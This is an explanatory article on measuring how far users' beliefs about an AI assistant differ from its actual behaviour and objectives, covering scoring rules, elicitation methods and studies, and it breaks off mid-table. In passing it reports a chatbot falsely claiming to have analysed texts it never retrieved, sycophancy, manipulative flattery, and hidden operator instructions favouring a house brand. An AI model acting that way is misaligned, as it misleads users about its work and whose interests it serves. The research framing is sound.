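# Measuring the gap between what users believe an AI assistant is doing and what it does

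## What are a user's mental model and an assistant's policy?

People who use a conversational AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser, form beliefs about what it will do and whose interests it serves. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for the beliefs a person uses to explain and predict a system. In machine learning, an assistant's "policy" is how likely it is to give each possible response in each situation. A user's mental model can differ from the assistant's policy, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

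Suppose a woman asks the assistant on a retailer's website which vacuum cleaner to buy for a small flat with a dog. She assumes the answer depends on her needs, her budget and the quality of the machines. The retailer is the assistant's operator, the business that deploys it to customers, and has added an instruction she cannot see, which tells the assistant to put a house-brand product first where one is suitable. The assistant recommends the house brand, and every sentence of its answer may be true. If she would have predicted a different recommendation, there is a behaviour gap, a difference between what users predict the assistant will do and what it does. If the house-brand machine is the best one for her and she predicted the recommendation, she is right about the behaviour but still wrong about what it serves, which is an objective gap.

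### Mental models

*Reasoning about possibilities* traces the idea of a mental model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in the 1940s that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that the results can guide the next action. Philip Johnson-Laird's book *Mental Models* (1983) made this a theory of reasoning, in which people draw conclusions by picturing possibilities rather than by applying rules of logic. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) explained that these pictures are partial because working memory is small, so people leave out what is false in a situation and prefer to think about one possibility at a time. He gives the example of Al, who is a blood relative of Ben, who is a blood relative of Cath. Many people conclude that Al and Cath are blood relatives too, because they picture a line of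 descent and overlook the possibility that Al and Cath are Ben's parents. Similarly, a shopper who pictures the assistant as an adviser may never consider that it could be a salesman.

Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, distinguishes Johnson-Laird's temporary sketches from the lasting knowledge that people bring to a domain. Research on technology mostly uses the term in the second sense, which is the one that matters for AI assistants. The classic statement of this sense is the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's 1983 chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*. Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. Their models were incomplete and unstable, and they mixed up the features of similar machines. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, whether or not the calculator needed clearing. Using one rule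 for every machine takes a few extra keystrokes, but it saves people from having to remember which machine is which. Norman concluded that a mental model need not be accurate, and usually is not, but "must be functional", meaning good enough to get a workable result.

A workable mental model can still be expensive. Gentner reports the anthropologist Willett Kempton's interviews about home heating, in which some people said the thermostat works like a valve or gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the furnace work harder. In most household systems, the thermostat only sets the temperature at which the furnace stops. Records from real homes showed the patterns that the two beliefs would produce. Some families changed the setting twice a day, while others moved it up and down constantly, which used a lot of fuel. Everyday use does little to expose the mistake, because the house gets warm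 either way.

Mental models change with experience. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe them as continuously evolving, but add that people filter new information through the model they already hold, which can make them resist contrary evidence.

Older research on computers tended to leave out a system's purpose. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review from the 1980s, defined a user's mental model as an understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way. A footnote excluded descriptions of the system's purpose as shallow and unhelpful for getting work done. That was reasonable for a text editor, whose purpose nobody disputed, but it doesn't suit the vacuum-cleaner case, where the customer is wrong about the purpose.

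### Functional models, structural models and folk theories

A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, and a structural model also covers how the system works inside. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tried to produce each kind in users of an internet radio station that recommended songs. All 62 participants learned to operate it and heard that it would play music by similar artists. Half of them also learned how the software used the words people use to describe an artist's music to calculate similarity. This half scored higher on a test of understanding, both at the start and after five days of use. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so the extra lesson improved understanding more than ordinary use did.

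More structural knowledge of an assistant does not always make users better at judging its output. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI writing assistant and planted spelling and grammar errors in its suggestions. Participants who had watched a video on how the assistant works understood it better than those who had learned only how to use it, but their letters contained more grammatical errors and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. The researchers suggest that these participants trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it.

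A folk theory is an informal explanation that ordinary users give for how a technology works or whom it serves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the broader family of intuitive theories as informal and usually incomplete understandings that arise without explicit instruction. The terms "functional" and "structural" classify knowledge by its content, whereas "folk theory" refers to an explanation's origin and scope. One folk theory can therefore include claims about what an assistant does, guesses about how it works and a view of its maker's motives. According to Gentner, mental models are typically more specific than folk theories. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

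People hold conflicting folk theories about chatbots. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of chatbot responses to 34 people. One response in each pair was neutral, and the other used a manipulative tactic such as excessive flattery. Some participants took the flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them. Others insisted that the system was merely predicting text. A middle group agreed that the system had no inner states but still described its replies in terms of care or disappointment.

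### Four things a user can be wrong about

Users can be wrong about an assistant in at least four ways. Several of the examples below come from *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026). Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues interviewed 20 people, recruited through a London university, while they used Copilot to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. This sample can show which beliefs exist but not how common they are.

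- Capability is what the assistant can do. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a user named Guinzburg, whom ChatGPT assured that it was analysing Guinzburg's writing when it had not retrieved the texts at all. People can also credit a system with too little. Sanchez and colleagues give the case of a programmer who believes that a coding assistant cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and who may as a result send sensitive data to an outside company.
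- Behaviour is what the assistant will do. Many of Seymour's participants believed that the same question would bring the same answer later, so long as the underlying sources stayed the same. Language models are probabilistic, and the answer can vary. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, reports that users typically underestimate sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter them.
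- Mechanism is how the assistant produces its answers. Most often Seymour's participants pictured Copilot as running a web search and summarising the results, which was close to the truth. One of them thought the results were the top searches on Google, though Copilot used Bing.
- Objective is what the behaviour serves. One participant wondered whether websites paid to appear in Copilot's answers, and many supposed that Microsoft had programmed it to favour Microsoft's own pages. The study recorded these suspicions and did not set out to test them.

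These errors are partly independent. Mistaking Bing for Google probably does a user no harm. The woman buying a vacuum cleaner may know that the assistant is a language model, know that it can compare prices and correctly guess the form of its answer, and still be wrong about its objective. Her mistake will also stay hidden as long as the same machine suits both her and the retailer. It affects her predictions only when their interests diverge, which is when she most needs to be right. What follows is mainly about behaviour and objective. Capability and mechanism matter mostly because mistakes about them can lead to mistakes about the other two.

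### Policy and specification

Machine-learning researchers write a policy as π(response | situation), the probability of a response given a situation. The situation includes everything the assistant's output can depend on: the user's words, the earlier conversation, any documents or search results, and the operator's instructions. Suppose that in conversations like the one above, the assistant puts the house brand first 80% of the time with the retailer's instruction and would do so 30% of the time without it. The customer cannot work out either number from the one conversation she sees, and a friend who asks the same question may get a different answer.

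Most of a policy comes from training. In pretraining, developers adjust a neural network's many numerical settings so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in a very large collection. The resulting network can continue an advertisement as readily as a consumer report. Developers then train it on feedback. In a common version, people choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the first network more likely to produce answers that the second scores highly. Another AI model can replace the human judges, often by applying a set of written principles.

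The operator's instructions come last, after training. They usually appear at the start of the conversation, where the user can't see them, and they change what the network responds to without changing the network itself. A retailer can therefore take just an afternoon to change what the assistant tells customers, since no retraining is needed.

The specification is the developer's written statement of how the assistant should behave. In an older scheme, Norman distinguished the system itself, the conceptual model of it that a designer or teacher draws up, the user's mental model, and the researcher's account of that mental model. A specification resembles the designer's conceptual model, but Norman required a conceptual model to be accurate, whereas a specification states an aim that training may not achieve. Comparing users' beliefs with the specification therefore shows whether they have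 understood the developer's plan, but researchers must compare those beliefs with the policy to find out whether users can predict the assistant. Researchers' accounts of users' mental models also call for caution, because interviews, drawings and tests only approximate what someone believes.

### What "optimizing for" can mean

People often ask what an assistant "is optimizing for", and the phrase has at least four meanings. It can mean the training reward, which in the vacuum-cleaner case might be the approval of judges who compared answers on many subjects. It can mean the assistant's instructions to favour the house brand. It can mean what the developer of the underlying language model intended, which may have been honest and useful advice. Or it can mean the tendency the network learned, which may match none of these. For example, if judges tended to prefer answers that agreed with the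 questioner, the assistant may lean towards whichever brand the customer mentions first.

Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction between manipulation that designers intend, such as training a model to maximise screen time, and manipulation that is a by-product of biased data or badly calibrated training. Their participants split in a similar way when asked who was responsible. In a scenario where the chatbot feigned authority, 22 named the company and 8 named the model. Where it hid its reasoning, 13 named the model and 11 named the company. One participant thought the company had made the model behave this way on purpose, while another attributed such behaviour to the model's "nature".

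For measurement, it is most useful to define the objective as whatever the assistant's behaviour in fact serves, whether because of training, instructions or both. A developer's intention that doesn't affect behaviour then belongs to the specification. The training reward is evidence about the objective but doesn't settle it, because a network can learn a habit that merely coincided with high scores during training. Without a convention like this, a user who answers "it is trying to please me" could be right about the learned tendency and wrong about the specification, and researchers would have no agreed way to mark the answer.

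### Expecting and wanting

"Expect" is also ambiguous, since a customer who "expects honest advice" may be forecasting honesty or demanding it. A predictive expectation is only the forecast, meaning what a user thinks the assistant will do, whether or not they want it to. One of Shi's participants said of advertisements in chatbot answers, with some resignation, that "everyone expects this to be part of the business model". If the advertisements then appear, that person has no behaviour gap, and any complaint they make about the advertisements is about the policy. Seymour's participants suspected both paid placement and a preference for Microsoft's pages, but they often viewed the first as dishonest and the second as ordinary business. If a survey's only question is whether an assistant "met expectations", its results mix forecasts with wishes.

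### Acting on the belief

The forecasts matter because people act on them. People delegate work based on what they believe the assistant will leave alone, as the programmer with the ignore list does. They also disclose personal information. Seymour and colleagues found that participants very quickly gave Copilot a good deal of it, and that none asked Copilot what would happen to the data. One participant realised only when the interviewer raised privacy that someone's religion could be inferred from a request for halal restaurants.

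Most participants also trusted Copilot's answers because they came with links, which they did not open. One participant who did follow a citation, on the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, found a National Health Service page about talking to people in distress. Copilot had apparently cited it because it described a training course called "Sage and Thyme". The participant had assumed that the page was reliable because of its source, and began to doubt the answer only when the interviewer asked what the page was about.

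## How can the gap between belief and behaviour be calculated?

An assistant's policy is a set of probabilities, so researchers can compare it with a user's beliefs most directly if they collect the beliefs as probabilities too. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Choose a set of situations, such as 50 questions that shoppers might ask a retailer's assistant, and sort the possible responses into categories. Two may be enough: the assistant puts a sponsored product first, or it doesn't.
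2. Ask the user how likely each category is in each situation.
3. Put each question to the assistant many times and count how often each category comes up.
4. Choose a distance, meaning a formula that turns the believed and actual probabilities for one situation into a single number.
5. Average those numbers over the situations, giving each situation a weight for how much it matters.

Write b(s) for the user's beliefs about situation s, π(s) for the assistant's measured frequencies there, d for the distance and w(s) for the weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Then:

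behaviour gap = Σ w(s) · d(b(s), π(s)), summed over all situations s

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made a calculation of this kind in *Strangers to Themselves*, but their forecasters were language models predicting their own behaviour. In their sycophancy test, each situation was a subject from a standard multiple-choice exam, and they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back.

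The choice of categories affects the size of the measured gap. A shopper may correctly predict that the house brand will appear somewhere in the answer but be badly wrong about whether it comes first.

### Three distances

With two categories, one number describes each side. Let p be the actual probability that the assistant puts a sponsored product first, and q the probability the user expects. Three common distances are:

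absolute error = |q − p|

squared error = (q − p)²

Kullback-Leibler divergence = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is a measure from information theory of how much more the assistant's responses surprise this user, on average, than they would surprise someone who knew the real frequencies. Surprise at a response is −ln of the probability the person gave it, and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. With more than two categories, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all of them, where p is a category's real frequency and q is the probability the user gave it.

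Suppose the assistant recommends a sponsored product 60% of the time. For a user who expects 20%, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), which comes to 0.66 − 0.28, or 0.38 nats. The table gives the results for this user and three others.

| User expects | Absolute error | Squared error | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
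| 95% | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 | infinite |

The user who expects 95% is closer to the truth than the one who expects 20% when measured by absolute or squared error, but further away when measured by divergence. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that different scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited observations, so researchers have to choose a score that suits their purpose. Absolute error is the easiest to explain, since 0.40 means 40 percentage points.

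The infinite value in the last row is a practical problem because people often say they are 100% sure. Researchers can cap answers below 100%, but the result depends on the cap. Treating 100% as 99% gives a divergence of 1.18 nats, and treating it as 99.9% gives 2.09.

Divergence is more useful than squared error for rare behaviour. If one user thinks the assistant does something harmful 1% of the time when the real figure is 6%, and another expects 50% when the real figure is 55%, their squared errors are identical. The divergences are about 0.059 and 0.005 nats, so the error about the rare behaviour counts nearly twelve times as much. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) expresses this as a weight function, which gives how heavily a small error is penalised at each point q on the probability scale. For the logarithmic score, which corresponds to the divergence,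 the weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. For squared error, the weight is the same everywhere.

### What averages hide

Suppose one user expects a sponsored product 20% of the time and another expects it 100% of the time. Their average belief is 60%, exactly right, yet each of them is off by 0.4. A survey that reported only the average would find no gap at all. Researchers therefore need to calculate each person's error before averaging. With squared error, the two parts separate neatly:

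average squared error = (average belief − p)² + variance of the beliefs

For these two users, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.16. A large first term means that users share a misconception, which a single correction might fix. If the second term is large, users disagree with one another, and the same correction would make some users' beliefs less accurate.

Averaging over situations can hide errors too. For example, an assistant might put a sponsored product first for 90% of questions about electrical goods and 30% of questions about books, with the two kinds equally common. A user who estimates 60% for both would have the overall rate right but be off by 0.3 for each kind. Blandfort and Pawar report both the mean absolute error, which would be 0.3 here, and the signed bias (the average of q − p), which would be 0.

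Their main measure was a correlation, which shows whether predictions rise and fall with the measured rates. It doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A user who guesses 30 points too low in every situation would still have a perfect correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar found both kinds of error when they gave language models only a description of a situation and had them predict their own behaviour. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' behaviour, and the signed bias was −0.19, mostly because the models understated harmful behaviour.

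### Paying for honest probabilities

The calculation assumes that users report what they believe. Some will answer without thinking, and others will round up to sound decisive. A researcher can pay users for accuracy, but an obvious payment scheme encourages them to exaggerate.

Suppose a user believes there is a 60% chance that the assistant will recommend a sponsored product. The researcher runs the assistant once and pays the user $1 multiplied by the probability the user gave to the outcome that occurs. An honest answer of 60% earns an average of 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 52 cents, while an answer of 100% earns an average of 60 cents. Gneiting and Raftery explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) that this payment rule, called the "linear score", has intuitive appeal but rewards people for overstating the probability of the outcome they think most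 likely.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a well-known one in 1950, with a penalty of (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the researcher pays a dollar minus this penalty, someone who believes the event is 60% likely can expect to earn 76 cents by reporting 60% and 60 cents by reporting 100%. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the person gave to what happened.

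The Brier score works because the expected penalty splits into two parts:

expected penalty = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The user controls only the first part, which is smallest when q equals p and is also the squared error from the previous table. Similarly, the logarithmic score's expected penalty exceeds its minimum by exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Researchers can therefore use the same formula to pay users and to measure the gap. Absolute error still describes a gap fairly once the user has honestly reported a probability, but paying people by their absolute error on single responses would bring back the linear score.

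Proper scoring also helps to separate forecasts from wishes. A shopper who says "0%" because a shop's assistant ought to be honest will lose money if it isn't, which gives them a reason to report what they expect instead of what they think should happen. But the incentive is weak near the right answer. In the example above, saying 50% instead of 60% costs only one cent. The incentive also works only on people who understand the payment and care about it. Many studies don't use proper scoring. For example, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer various questions correctly and paid each respondent a flat $2.50 for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes.

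### Which situations should count most

If every conversation counts equally, common situations dominate the average, even when they matter little. Suppose a shop's assistant gets 990 questions about accessories and 10 about a recalled battery. Users' predictions are off by 0.4 on accessories and by 0.2 on the battery. The frequency-weighted gap is 0.398, nearly all of it from accessories.

Suppose that being wrong matters 500 times as much for the battery as for an accessory. Multiplying each frequency by its stakes gives the accessories a total weight of 990 and the battery 5,000, and the stakes-weighted gap is 0.233. If the company redesigns the assistant so that the accessory error falls to 0.2, the frequency-weighted gap drops by half, to 0.2. The stakes-weighted gap also falls to 0.2, but that is only a 14% drop, because the redesign didn't change the battery error.

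The figure of 500 is a judgement about harm, and people will dispute it. Publishing the error for each situation lets readers apply their own weights. Rare situations also need deliberate sampling, since a random set of 50 questions from this shop would most likely contain none about the battery.

Weighting by use brings a further complication, because people's beliefs about an assistant affect what they use it for. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, and users realise this. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and users conclude that it can do all mathematics. The second model can answer every question the first can, and more, but it makes more mistakes in use because people give it single-variable problems. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for how people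 extend what they have seen of a model to new questions.

A gap weighted by actual use can completely miss cases where users underestimate an assistant. If users wrongly believe that it cannot read a contract, they never give it one, so the measure leaves contracts out. To detect these missed opportunities, researchers need a set of situations that users did not choose.

### Noise ceilings

An erratic policy limits how well anyone could predict an assistant's behaviour. If an assistant recommends a sponsored product 60% of the time, apparently at random, even someone who knows that figure can guess the next response correctly only 60% of the time. If the figure is 95%, they can guess correctly 95% of the time. A study that counts only right and wrong guesses would therefore make users of the erratic assistant look less well informed, even if they knew just as much. The Brier score includes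 a term for this unpredictability, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the assistant recommends the sponsored product. The term is 0.24 for the first assistant and about 0.05 for the second, regardless of the forecaster's skill.

Comparing probabilities with frequencies avoids the problem in principle, but researchers have to estimate the frequencies from a limited number of runs. If the true rate is 60% and they run the assistant 20 times, about one experiment in four will give a frequency below 50% or above 70%. A user who correctly said 60% would then appear wrong.

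A noise ceiling is the best score a perfect predictor could get given the measurement noise. Blandfort and Pawar estimated theirs by simulation, and excluded cases where behaviour was too noisy or too nearly constant to rank situations meaningfully. When they showed models the exact test questions, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.24. The median result was 27% of its ceiling, so noise explained only a small part of the failure.

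Comparisons between assistants need a similar correction. Gneiting and Raftery describe the "skill score" that weather forecasters use, which sets a simple reference forecast at 0 and an ideal forecast at 1. For an assistant, the reference might be to predict its overall rate of the behaviour in every situation. A user with a negative score would do better to give that rate every time and ignore the details of the question. Skill scores are generally not proper, so they are better suited to reporting results than to setting users' payments.

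A low upper limit on the behaviour gap does not mean that users can tell which answers to trust. Someone who knows that an assistant gives a wrong dose one time in ten has no behaviour gap, but still cannot tell which doses are wrong.

### Explicability in AI planning

Researchers in AI planning, who study how software agents and robots choose sequences of actions, have a related measure called explicability. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define it as how close a plan is to the observer's expectations. The observer has a mental model of the agent, and that model produces a set of expected plans. The researcher measures the distance from the agent's actual plan to each of them and keeps the smallest:

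distance from expectation = min D(actual plan, expected plan), over all expected plans

Explicability is higher when this number is lower. In one illustration, a robot takes a roundabout route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm expects the robot to go straight to the goal, so the detour has low explicability.

One of several ways to define D is to divide the number of actions that appear in both plans by the number of different actions in the two plans together, then subtract the result from 1. Suppose a shopper expects an assistant to search the catalogue, filter by budget, compare reviews and recommend a product. Instead, it searches, filters, checks a list of sponsors and recommends a product. The plans share three of five actions, so the distance is 0.4. This measure ignores order, so if one driver signals before turning and another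 performs the same actions but signals only after parking, the distance between their plans is 0.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) uses plan costs instead. A plan is explicable if the observer would judge its cost to be close to that of the best available plan. Two routes of equal length can then be equally explicable even if they share no streets.

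Unlike the behaviour gap, explicability doesn't account for how strongly the observer expected each plan. If a shopper thinks the assistant will probably compare reviews but might check sponsors, and both plans are in the expected set, either one scores perfectly. An assistant that always checked sponsors would therefore be fully explicable but still have a large behaviour gap. Explicability suits a robot carrying out one long plan in view of a supervisor, but frequencies work better for an assistant that answers similar questions thousands of times. An agent can raise its explicability by choosing a plan closer to what the observer expects, or by correcting the observer's mental model, which planning researchers call model reconciliation.

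### Scoring beliefs about objectives

The objective gap is harder to score, because an assistant's behaviour may not show what its objective is. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simple example from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" called for the same moves. The agent had learned to reach the end, but this became clear only when the coin was somewhere else. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, so knowing the training reward would not have revealed the objective it learned.

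The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several objectives often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that any such inference also needs an assumption about how objectives lead to behaviour, for example that the agent nearly always picks the best action for its purpose. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred objective may be wrong too.

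Researchers can score a user's belief about an assistant's objective in at least three ways. One is to ask the user to rank possible aims, such as finding the best machine for the shopper, selling the house brand, or pleasing the shopper. Ranking is easy for users, but it doesn't record how sure they are. Suppose the true aim is to sell the house brand. One user gives the three aims probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. Both rank the true aim second, although the second user considers it more than twice as likely as the first user does.

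Asking users for their probabilities keeps that information and allows proper scoring. The logarithmic penalty is 1.61 for the first user and 0.80 for the second. However, the researcher has to know the assistant's true aim, which usually means having implanted it. The candidate aims also have to be mutually exclusive, but a real assistant may serve the shopper and the retailer at once. For both rankings and probabilities, the list of candidates may suggest a suspicion the user never had.

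The third method is to ask users to predict what the assistant will do when the candidate aims conflict. If the house-brand vacuum cleaner is clearly worse for the shopper, an assistant that serves the shopper should rarely recommend it, and one that serves the retailer should recommend it often. The researcher can score the prediction against measured frequencies with the formulas above, without knowing the true aim or mentioning any aims to the user. This method is the best of the three for most purposes because it tests the belief where it affects what the user should do.

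It still leaves some ambiguity about what the user believes. Suppose an assistant that serves the shopper would recommend the inferior house brand 10% of the time, by mistake, and one that serves the retailer would do so 90% of the time. A user who predicts 26% may think there is a one-in-five chance that the assistant serves the retailer, since 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. Or the user may be certain that it serves the shopper but expect it to misjudge the vacuum cleaners 26% of the time. Skalse and Abate describe the same difficulty, which here applies to the user's prediction.

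Adding more situations helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, in a simplified setting, observing two agents with the same objective can be enough to identify it, up to a constant, if they differ in how heavily they discount future rewards. A researcher studying the shop's assistant could similarly keep the vacuum cleaners the same and change the retailer's profit on the house brand. A user who suspects the assistant of serving the retailer should predict more house-brand recommendations as the profit rises, while one who only thinks it judges vacuum cleaners badly should predict no change.

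## What do interviews, drawings and surveys reveal about users' beliefs?

Researchers who score users' beliefs about an assistant's aims need a list of candidate aims, and their list may omit aims that users have in mind. Open elicitation methods let users supply the content. Elicitation means getting people to reveal their beliefs in a form others can examine. In a proposal for a 2027 workshop, Sanchez and colleagues group the methods into families. Researchers lead the conversation in interviews, while participants lead it when they think aloud or teach the system to someone else. Drawing and card sorting produce an object to analyse, and comprehension scales and prediction tests collect structured judgements. The methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

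### Interviews, think-aloud and teach-back

An interviewer might ask the woman buying a vacuum cleaner what she thinks happened between her question and the answer, and later why the assistant listed the house brand first. This method depends on her being able to put her beliefs into words. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, reports that interviewees in the United States and India lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and used words like "thinking" and "reading" instead. If the shopper says that the assistant "wants" her to buy the house brand, she may believe that it serves the retailer, or she may just have no other way to say that the house brand came first. The interviewer can help to distinguish the two by asking, for example, whether the assistant would still recommend that machine if the shop earned nothing on it.

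*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that users developing a mental model of a system imagine themselves doing its work. If asked why an AI assistant chose a particular product, a shopper may therefore give the reason she would have had for choosing it.

In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking while they use the system, as Norman's calculator users did. The researcher doesn't raise the assistant's aims. If a shopper mutters "of course, it's their own brand", she has volunteered a suspicion, which is better evidence than the same words in reply to a question about bias. Silence is harder to interpret, because she may suspect nothing or may be busy reading.

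Think-aloud also helps researchers write better survey questions. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, Gero and colleagues listened to people think aloud as they played a word-guessing game with an AI partner, and used their remarks to identify the main features of their mental models. A much larger group then played online and answered a survey. Players who won more often had better estimates of what the AI could do.

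In teach-back, the user explains the system to someone else. The shopper might have to tell her mother what to watch out for and how the assistant decides what to recommend. A listener needs the steps in order, so gaps in the shopper's understanding become obvious. But she may invent a step to fill a gap, and the researcher could mistake it for something she already believed. She may also leave out a vague suspicion about the retailer because it doesn't seem solid enough to teach.

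### Drawing, card sorting and repertory grids

Drawing works best for beliefs about parts and the connections between them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, had people sketch on a shared screen how ChatGPT turns their input into a response, while explaining the sketch. Such a diagram has no obvious place for an aim. To elicit beliefs about aims, a researcher could ask the shopper to draw everyone who has a say in the recommendation, with arrows showing who tells whom what. If she leaves out the retailer, she may not know that it can instruct the assistant, or she may have thought the exercise was about computers.

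In card sorting, people group cards that seem to belong together. The shopper's cards might read "lowest price", "good for dog hair", "house brand" and "sponsored", and she could sort them by how much each matters to the assistant. The disadvantage is that the "sponsored" card may give her an idea she didn't have before.

In a related method, people rate how closely each pair of concepts is related. This soon becomes tiring, according to an article on measuring mental models in UX Magazine, since 5 concepts need 10 comparisons but 15 need 105. The ratings also don't show how the concepts are related. A shopper who rates "retailer" and "recommendation" as closely related may think that the retailer influences the recommendation, or only that it stocks the recommended machine.

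The repertory grid, which the American psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s, gets people to supply their own categories. A researcher might ask a shopper to compare the shop's AI assistant, a salesman, a consumer magazine, a search engine and a knowledgeable friend. The shopper considers three at a time and says how two are alike and different from the third. She might say that the salesman has something to sell her but the magazine and the friend don't. "Has something to sell me" then becomes a scale, and she rates all five on it, including the assistant.

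This method suits questions about aims because the researcher never has to mention a commercial motive. The choice of examples still matters, because including a salesman brings selling to mind, whereas using only software might lead the participant to talk about speed or ease of use. The procedure is also slow, and grids can be hard to compare when two people produce different scales.

### Closed survey questions

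A closed question gives everyone the same options, so researchers can count the answers and estimate how common a belief is. But respondents have to choose among the researcher's ideas, and the wording can strongly affect the results. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, with a base of 2,050 people, included the statement "I believe the primary purpose of AI is to assist, enhance, and empower consumers". Someone who agrees may be describing AI as it is or as it ought to be. The statement mentions no other purpose, such as making money for the company, and it is about AI in general rather than a particular assistant.

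Trust questionnaires can mix beliefs about a chatbot's objective with beliefs about its competence. *Vibe Check* (2025), a study of how a chatbot's personality affects users' opinions of it, used the item "I am suspicious of the chatbot's intent, action, or outputs". A person who thinks the chatbot means well but makes mistakes could agree as strongly as one who thinks it serves a seller's interests. The same questionnaire has items on whether the chatbot is deceptive and whether it is dependable, so an average over all the items would combine the two kinds of belief.

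More concrete questions avoid some of this. According to UX Magazine, the psychologist Stephen Payne asked people what a cash machine would do in response to various inputs. Their predictions revealed widely differing beliefs about what information a bank card stores. A researcher could similarly ask the shopper to predict which product the assistant would recommend when her interests conflict with the shop's.

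### How researchers choose a method

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models, especially in research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance systems. A difference between what drivers and chatbot users appear to believe could therefore come partly from the methods used to study them.

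The review also found that some studies evaluated people's understanding of a particular system, while others explored their general theories about a class of systems. These goals call for different questions, because someone may believe that chatbots in general serve advertisers but make an exception for the one they use every day. Analogies and human-like descriptions were also common, and they don't fit neatly into the older division between functional and structural models. The review offers nine guidelines to help researchers choose their methods more deliberately.

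Research on conversational agents has the same lack of common standards. In *How to Answer Why*, Schrills and Franke (2020) described how to survey users' mental models validly as a key question. In *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, Cena and Grasso (2025) reviewed 48 studies from 2000 to 2023, a period that mostly predates ChatGPT, and found inconsistent methods and no standard way to evaluate those models. They also found that an agent's communication style, embodiment and role all influenced what users believed about it, so a friendlier manner might change users' answers even if the agent otherwise behaved the same.

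### How users think chatbots produce answers

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people in July and August 2023, 18 of whom used ChatGPT and one Bing's chatbot. Most used a chatbot at least weekly, since pilot interviews had shown that people with little experience had little to say. Each participant brought at least three past conversations, which gave the interview something concrete to discuss. After the drawing exercise, the researchers sorted the accounts of how the chatbot produces a response into three mental models:

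- Four participants pictured the process as a kind of magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out.
- Eight pictured a "super searcher" that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. One of them expected humans to take part in producing the responses.
- Six described a single trained model that generates the response word by word, with an element of chance.

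All six people in the last group had technical backgrounds, but three other technically trained participants described magic or a search. Lin (2026) makes a compatible point in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, arguing that the "folk" in "folk theory" describes a way of explaining, not a person's level of expertise. Researchers can hold an informal theory alongside a technical one.

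Nineteen interviews can't show how common each mental model is. For that there is a survey of 2,301 American adults from August 2025 by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses the full dataset, which is weighted to represent the country. Asked what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt, people answered as follows:

| Answer | Share |
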